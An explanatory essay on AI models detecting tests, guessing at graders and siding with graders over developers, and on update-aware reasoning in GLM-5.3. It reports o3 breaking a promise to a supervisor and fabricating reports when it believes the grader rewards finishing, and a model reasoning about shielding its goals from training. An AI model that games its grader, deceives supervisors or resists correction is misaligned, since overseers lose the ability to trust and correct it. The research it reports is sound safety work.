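A model can score well at detecting tests and still be wrong most of the time when it suspects one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, and that one conversation in a hundred is a test. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would suspect 80 of the 100 tests and 1,980 of the 9,900 real conversations, so about 4% of its suspicions would be correct. To judge its situation well, a model needs to know what tests look like and also how common they are, which it can't easily learn from a single conversation.

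Models sometimes think about graders during real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a recent sample of OpenAI staff's work with Codex, the company's coding agent. In a sample from ChatGPT, the figure was about 0.03% of the model's turns. We can't compare the two rates directly because they come from different models. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model was aware of being in real use.

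Newer models are more capable than any that Needham and colleagues tested. In a November 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts 34% of the time, but only 7% when one line told it that the task was a benchmark. If the model had already been treating the task as a benchmark, we would expect the line to make little difference. It may not have recognized the benchmark, or it may have recognized it but not taken that into account. It may also have read the line as a hint that shortcuts wouldn't count.

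OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same month, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Given the results for o3, this may not mean that it recognises tests more accurately, since a model that mentioned tests more often in every setting would also show more of these signs.

### Who do models think is testing them?

Models make clearer mistakes about who is behind a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that, across the five tests, OpenAI's o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", although Redwood had not trained it.

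Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that this may not be a mistake. o3 seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or testing, and the name often appeared when the model was recalling similar tasks, some of which it may have imagined. If o3 did mean Redwood specifically, its error looks like the one an astronomer would have made by attributing BLC1 to Proxima Centauri, since the model was right that there was a source but wrong about which one.

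A researcher could try to tell the two explanations apart by clearly naming a different organisation in the test. If o3 meant the real Redwood, it should usually switch to the new name. If it meant "whoever tests AI systems", it might use both names.

Either way, the model must have read the name "Redwood" somewhere, because the arrangement of tasks alone could not lead a learner to that word. The example learner would not make this particular error, because it has never heard of any organisation it could name.

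Models also guess how their graders work. In the test with falsifiable records, o3 suggested that the scoring might use a language model to judge whether its answer was believable, or might look for certain keywords. Both are reasonable guesses about how people build tests, and they are more useful to a model than an organisation's name. However, the transcripts alone don't show how often such guesses are right. These studies also don't test whether a model can infer the sort of thing Philo wanted to know, such as how many makers there are or how skilled they are.

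### What do they think the grader wants?

A model can recognise a test and still misjudge its purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which the right behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions. The model may correctly conclude that somebody is testing its alignment, but wrongly think that the test rewards always following instructions. They offer this as an illustration and don't say how often it happens.

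Their other results suggest that thinking about rewards doesn't reliably lead a model to what the testers want. In one test, the model privately answers a survey that determines what powers it will have later. It then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse the powers if the answers suggest that it wants too much control. Like Philo with his list of gods, o3 thought of more possibilities during training without getting much better at choosing between them. It considered a wider and wider range of ideas about what the test rewarded, but its rate of bad behaviour ended up close to where it started.

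Models have had more success with a related task. Needham and colleagues also asked them what various tests were for, and the models did far better than chance. But this is easier than inferring a trainer's purposes, because many tests closely resemble published ones and a model can recognise the type. A model may also learn little from a test's purpose about why anyone trained it.

### When the grader and the developers disagree

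Even if a model does exactly what its developers want, it may be doing so only because it thinks the grader rewards it. Its behaviour can't distinguish the two motives as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe an imaginary world in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
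2. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of memos, news articles, papers and other documents. These say what each authority prefers but not how AI models behave, so that there is no behaviour to imitate.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

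If f is some behaviour, such as using double quotation marks, and R is how often it occurs, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, the other authority doesn't) − R(the other authority wants f, the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. A fixed habit would give a gap of about zero, because the model would behave the same way whatever it believed. The measure can therefore distinguish siding with the grader from a fixed habit, which a count of good and bad behaviour would not.

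The researchers put two authorities in conflict because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model might similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, which is often a sensible guess. Giving the two authorities opposite wishes rules out this inference.

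Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in the capability stage, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. How strongly they sided with one of those three over another changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read about authorities.

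They then moved from quotation marks to honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it must either break the promise or leave its work unfinished. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
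| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version. The early version's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could fabricate reports.

In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any deception as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and broke its promise. It had separate beliefs about what its developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, and it acted on its belief about the grader.

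The researchers had planted both beliefs, so neither was an inference from experience. Another copy of the late version wrote that it knew "from training details" that graders rewarded single quotation marks, but the details were fictional. The researchers scanned all the outputs and found no clear case of a model doubting such beliefs. A model's beliefs about its trainer may therefore depend heavily on what it has read, even if what it read is false. By contrast, documents about graders could neither inform nor mislead the example learner.

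Two tests give good reason to think that the method measures something real. Before using it on o3, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but it failed in three of four sets of tasks for the model trained to please users. The researchers also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with tests that could be cheated. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

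The evidence that ordinary training by reward increases this tendency is weaker, because it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on thousands of invented documents may also change more than the intended beliefs. The increase does make sense, since working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any task. Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more common, might show whether this is the cause.

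### Reasoning about one's own training

A model that thinks about its grader usually considers its score on the present task, but it can also consider how that score will change it. In October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report on Z.ai's model. While reading transcripts from standard tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in tasks that didn't mention training or future models.

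GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that if it behaved badly now, training might make that behaviour more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning", and their best guess is that it developed out of metagaming and reward-seeking during training.

The model was right about how training works but probably wrong about its situation. The transcripts came from tests, and a test doesn't normally change the weights of the model being tested. But the belief wasn't absurd, because developers sometimes use records of a model's behaviour to train its successors. The model could have learned how training works from published research, whereas the example learner would have to work it out from its own record.

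GLM-5.3 also relied on a view of its developers' purposes. In Højmark and Newman's examples, it seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. They warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals that the developers don't want. A model that is wrong about a grader usually gets low scores, and further training tends to correct the error. But if a model were wrong about what its developers wanted, and acted to keep training from changing its goals, it could prevent that correction while believing that it was doing what they wanted.
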